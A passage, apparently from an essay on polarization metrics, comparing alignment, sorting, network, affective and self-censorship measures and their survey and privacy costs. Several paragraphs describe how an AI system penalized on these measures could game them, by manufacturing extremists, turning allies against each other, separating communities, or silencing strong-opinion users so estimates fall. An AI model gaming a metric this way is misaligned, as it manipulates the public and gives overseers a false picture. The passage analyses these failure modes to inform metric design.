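The Wasserstein distance does detect the change from the independent public to the matched one if each person is treated as a point with two coordinates, one for each answer. The half of the population with mixed views must each change one answer, so the distance is 0.5 answers per person. The Wasserstein distance also detects a reversal that mutual information does not. If everyone who supports the tax switched from supporting immigration to opposing it, and everyone else switched from opposing it to supporting it, mutual information would stay at 0.693, but the Wasserstein distance would be 1.

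The Esteban–Ray figures treat each combination of answers as a group and count disagreements as distance. Huremović and Ozkes (2020), in *Polarization in Networks*, justify this kind of extension. They adapt the original axioms to groups connected in any pattern, instead of along a line, and find that only $\alpha=1$ satisfies them all. The index's reward for breaking up groups looks more sensible here, since it favours a public in which people side with different neighbours on different questions.

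With more than two issues, checking every pair can miss dependence among opinions. Suppose a quarter of people oppose all three policies under discussion, and the rest support exactly two, with equal numbers choosing each pair. Every policy has 50 percent support and every pair of opinions is independent, but anyone's answers on two policies determine their answer on the third. A penalty on correlations between pairs would be zero in this case.

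Iannucci, Faqeeh and colleagues (2024), in *Multiway Alignment of Political Attitudes*, propose a measure that catches such cases. For $k$ topics it is

$$A=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}S(T_i,\,C_{-i})$$

where $T_i$ divides people by their answer on topic $i$, and $C_{-i}$ divides them by their combination of answers on all the other topics. $S$ is the mutual information between these two divisions, rescaled so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. Their illustration has eight people and three evenly split issues. Without alignment, there are eight groups of one, and each person has just one other with whom they share no opinion. With full alignment there are two groups of four, so everyone has four such opponents.

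By this measure, alignment across seven issues and party preference rose between 2004 and 2020 in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. Abortion and LGBT rights were the most prominent pair in 2004, but by 2020 gun access and immigration were more closely aligned than any pair had been in 2004. From 2012 on, adding party preference to any three issues consistently raised the score.

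Lee and Sobel describe two studies of the same election surveys that disagree about earlier decades. Abramowitz and Saunders found that opinions became more consistent between 1982 and 2004, while Baldassarri and Gelman found little sign of this between 1972 and 2004. Later data point more clearly to a rise in consistency, including a moderate one in Canada between 1993 and 2019. All of this happened before chatbots had many users, so a penalty on linked opinions would need a baseline that includes the existing trend.

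Measured consistency also depends on the question. *A Political Spectrograph* (2025) finds that when Americans rate how liberal or conservative they are on global trade, their ratings are mostly close to their general ideology. When asked about specific trade policies, people across the ideological range broadly agree. A designer who used these self-ratings could therefore penalize an AI system for teaching people political labels, even if they still agreed about the policies.

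Measuring links of either kind requires the same people to answer all the questions, so a designer can't combine separate polls. Ten five-point questions allow almost 10 million combinations of answers, which makes most respondents unique and therefore easier to identify. Having so many combinations also makes sampling error much worse. Iannucci and colleagues recommend comparing the score with the one expected by chance, especially in small samples. Five questions with two possible answers each would allow only 32 combinations, but the survey would miss everything the designer didn't ask about.

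### Sorted groups

Opinions can also become linked to group membership. Suppose the public is distributed like "even" and belongs to two parties of equal size, each with the same mix of opinions. Then people change parties until one contains everyone who disagrees with the policy, the other contains everyone who agrees, and each has half of the neutral people. Nobody has changed their opinion, but the gap between the party averages has grown from 0 to 2.4 steps.

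The earlier formula for the variance of two equal camps extends to any set of groups. If group $g$ has a share $w_g$ of the population, average opinion $\mu_g$ and variance $\sigma_g^2$, then

$$\sigma^2=\underbrace{\sum_g w_g(\mu_g-\mu)^2}_{\text{between groups}}+\underbrace{\sum_g w_g\,\sigma_g^2}_{\text{within groups}}$$

The total stays at 2. The part between the parties rises from 0 to 1.44, and the part within them falls from 2 to 0.56. Mehlhaff's cluster-polarization coefficient is the between-group part divided by the total, so it rises from 0 to 0.72.

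*Effect of Electoral Seat Bias on Political Polarization* (2026), which simulates voters, uses an algorithm to group them into clusters of opinion rather than by party. However, adding clusters always raises the between-group part. If each of the five answers were its own cluster, the coefficient would be 1 for any public that wasn't unanimous. The study therefore divides the coefficient by the number of clusters minus one, but this means three perfectly uniform camps can't score above 0.5, however far apart they are.

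A penalty on this coefficient wouldn't reward an AI system for shrinking all disagreements by the same proportion, because the coefficient, like Sarle's, is a ratio. The system could also lower the penalty by creating extremists. The coefficient is 1 when every member of one party disagrees and every member of the other agrees. If half of each party then became extreme and the other half neutral, the party averages would stay the same, but the coefficient would fall to 0.5. A designer who also tracked the gap between the party averages, which *SimPol* lists as a separate measure, would see that the parties were no closer together.

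Asking respondents which party they support adds little to the cost of a survey, but it links each answer to another sensitive fact. Deciding whether to penalize sorting is harder. A chatbot that accurately told people which party shared their views would produce the same sorting as in the example, and many people would consider that a public service.

### Networks and hostility

A public can also become more divided because people stop talking to those who disagree with them. Hohmann, Devriendt and Coscia (2023), in *Quantifying ideological polarization on a network using generalized Euclidean distance*, measure how far apart opposing opinions are in a network of contacts:

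$$\delta=\sqrt{o^{\top}L^{\dagger}o}$$

Here $o$ lists everyone's opinion from −1 to 1, and $L^{\dagger}$ is a matrix calculated from who is connected to whom.

If four people form a chain and their opinions add up to zero, the formula reduces to adding up the opinions to the left of each of the three links, squaring each sum, and taking the square root of the total of the squares. With opinions in the order −1, 1, −1, 1, the sums are −1, 0 and −1, so the score is $\sqrt2$, or 1.41. In the order −1, −1, 1, 1, the sums are −1, −2 and −1, so the score is $\sqrt6$, or 2.45. Both chains have the same distribution of opinions, but in the second only one link connects people who disagree.

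The effect can be much larger in bigger networks. Hohmann and colleagues simulated eight communities and kept the opinion distribution fixed, with most people near one extreme or the other. When they replaced links between communities with links inside them, the score rose about fivefold. (Musco and colleagues use a simpler local measure, the share of a person's contacts who are on the same side of the average.)

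Affective polarization is hostility towards people with opposing views. An opinion scale doesn't record it. Suppose people in "split" rate the other side at 50 on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and a year later rate it at 20, while their opinions of the policy stay the same. They have become more hostile, but every opinion index is unchanged. Surveys usually measure this hostility with such ratings, or by asking whether people would accept a political opponent as a friend, neighbour or in-law.

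Hohmann and Coscia (2025), in *Estimating affective polarization on a social network*, point out that surveys can't show whether people act on these feelings. They instead calculate the rank correlation between how much two users of a social network disagree and how hostile their exchange is, then multiply it by $\delta$. In about 47 million tweets on COVID-19 by American users, the result was low in February 2020 and rose to high levels over the following months. But many users joined the discussion during that time, so the rise may not mean the original participants became more hostile.

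Their measure would be dangerous as a penalty. A rank correlation depends only on how the exchanges rank, so if every exchange became twice as hostile, the score wouldn't change. An AI system could also lower the score by setting allies against one another, because the correlation turns negative when people are most hostile to those they agree with. The score multiplies this correlation by $\delta$, so once the correlation is negative, the penalty would reward the system for increasing $\delta$ by separating opposing communities. Hohmann and Coscia consider a negative correlation unlikely in practice, but optimizing against the penalty might produce one.

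A survey question about feelings towards the other side is inexpensive to ask and avoids these problems, provided the designer penalizes the hostility itself. Network measures need far more data. A company would have to record who interacts with whom, estimate each person's opinion and, for the affective measure, classify the tone of their messages. The data would include people who never agreed to take part, because a contact list names other people. Even with all this data, the result can depend on which measure the company chooses. *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review which found that researchers disagree about whether echo chambers exist largely because they define and measure them differently.

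### Opinions people keep to themselves

If only people with strong opinions in "even" post about the policy, their posts have the same distribution as "split". Anyone who estimated public opinion from the posts would get a variance of 4 instead of 2. In *Rational Silence and False Polarization*, Sarkar and Hadfield (2024) explain how this could happen even if opinions never change.

In the model, opinions run from 0 to 1, and people on either side of 0.5 meet at random. Each person decides whether to speak and how harshly. People gain more from speaking if they hold a stronger opinion or are talking to an ally, and less if an opponent is harsh. The model subtracts from this gain an amount that rises with the speaker's harshness and includes penalties from a platform's moderators.

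If the two sides are equally large, there is an equilibrium in which everyone stays silent exactly when the average strength of opinion is below

$$\frac{c}{1+s(\lambda-1)}$$

Strength ranges from 0.5 for the most moderate people to 1 for the most extreme. Here $c$ is the cost of speaking, $s$ is the share of people expected to be allies, and $\lambda>1$ is the boost from talking to an ally. With $c=0.9$, $s=0.5$ and $\lambda=2$, the threshold is 0.6.

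The theorem is about average opinion strength, so Sarkar and Hadfield used simulations to see who stays silent. The simulations had 100 people, whose opinions clustered around 0.4 and 0.6, and organizations that sent signals about what each side thinks. Some organizations wanted as many people as possible to speak. Others wanted to push the average expressed opinion towards one extreme, and their best strategy was usually to make both sides look more extreme than they were, which kept moderates quiet. A recommender learned which organization's signals would get each user to speak.

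Supporters who stayed silent had an average opinion of 0.52, compared with 0.67 and 0.70 for those who joined the two kinds of community. The silent supporters believed the average opponent's opinion was 0.16, when it was actually 0.4. Stricter moderation for everyone made such misperceptions worse, because it silenced moderates first. Sarkar and Hadfield suggest more lenient moderation for people with moderate views, but acknowledge that regulating speech by its content may be unacceptable.

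The result follows partly from the model's assumption that people with strong opinions gain more from speaking. Real people may also stay silent because they are busy or bored, which, as Sarkar and Hadfield note, makes silence hard to interpret. But the model shows why posts are an unreliable basis for a penalty. Sarkar and Hadfield add that developers train AI models on the same posts, so those models may also learn a distorted picture of public opinion.

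An AI system penalized for polarization would gain by silencing people with extreme views, which is the opposite of the incentive that ideological organizations have in the model. Suppose the system estimates opinions from chats, and the strong supporters in "start" stop mentioning the policy because the chatbot gives dull answers or changes the subject whenever they do. If the estimate leaves out people who don't mention the policy, the variance falls by 42 percent, from 1.45 to 0.84, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

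Clicks are at least as easy to manipulate, because people can click only on what the system shows them. Wang and colleagues stress that exposure to content is different from a preference for it. If a recommender stopped showing radical articles, nobody would click on them, and opinions inferred from clicks could appear to have become moderate even if they hadn't changed. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' recommender, which estimates opinions from clicks, could have this problem. It could arise without any intent to deceive, since ordinary training would favour whatever lowered the estimate.

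A confidential survey by an independent organization would reveal the difference if it included people who never post and people who don't use the system. Comparing the survey's overall distribution with the one inferred from chats requires no access to anyone's conversations. Linking each person's answers to their chats would show more precisely who had gone quiet, but it would create a database of private opinions that a government or employer might want to see. People who knew about it might censor themselves even more.

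Respondents may hide unpopular opinions from a survey too. One remedy is randomized response, in which each person secretly flips a coin, answers truthfully on heads and says "yes" on tails, so a "yes" doesn't reveal what that person thinks. If 60 percent say "yes", about 20 percent hold the opinion. But at that share, the survey needs six times as many respondents to be as precise as a direct survey with honest answers.
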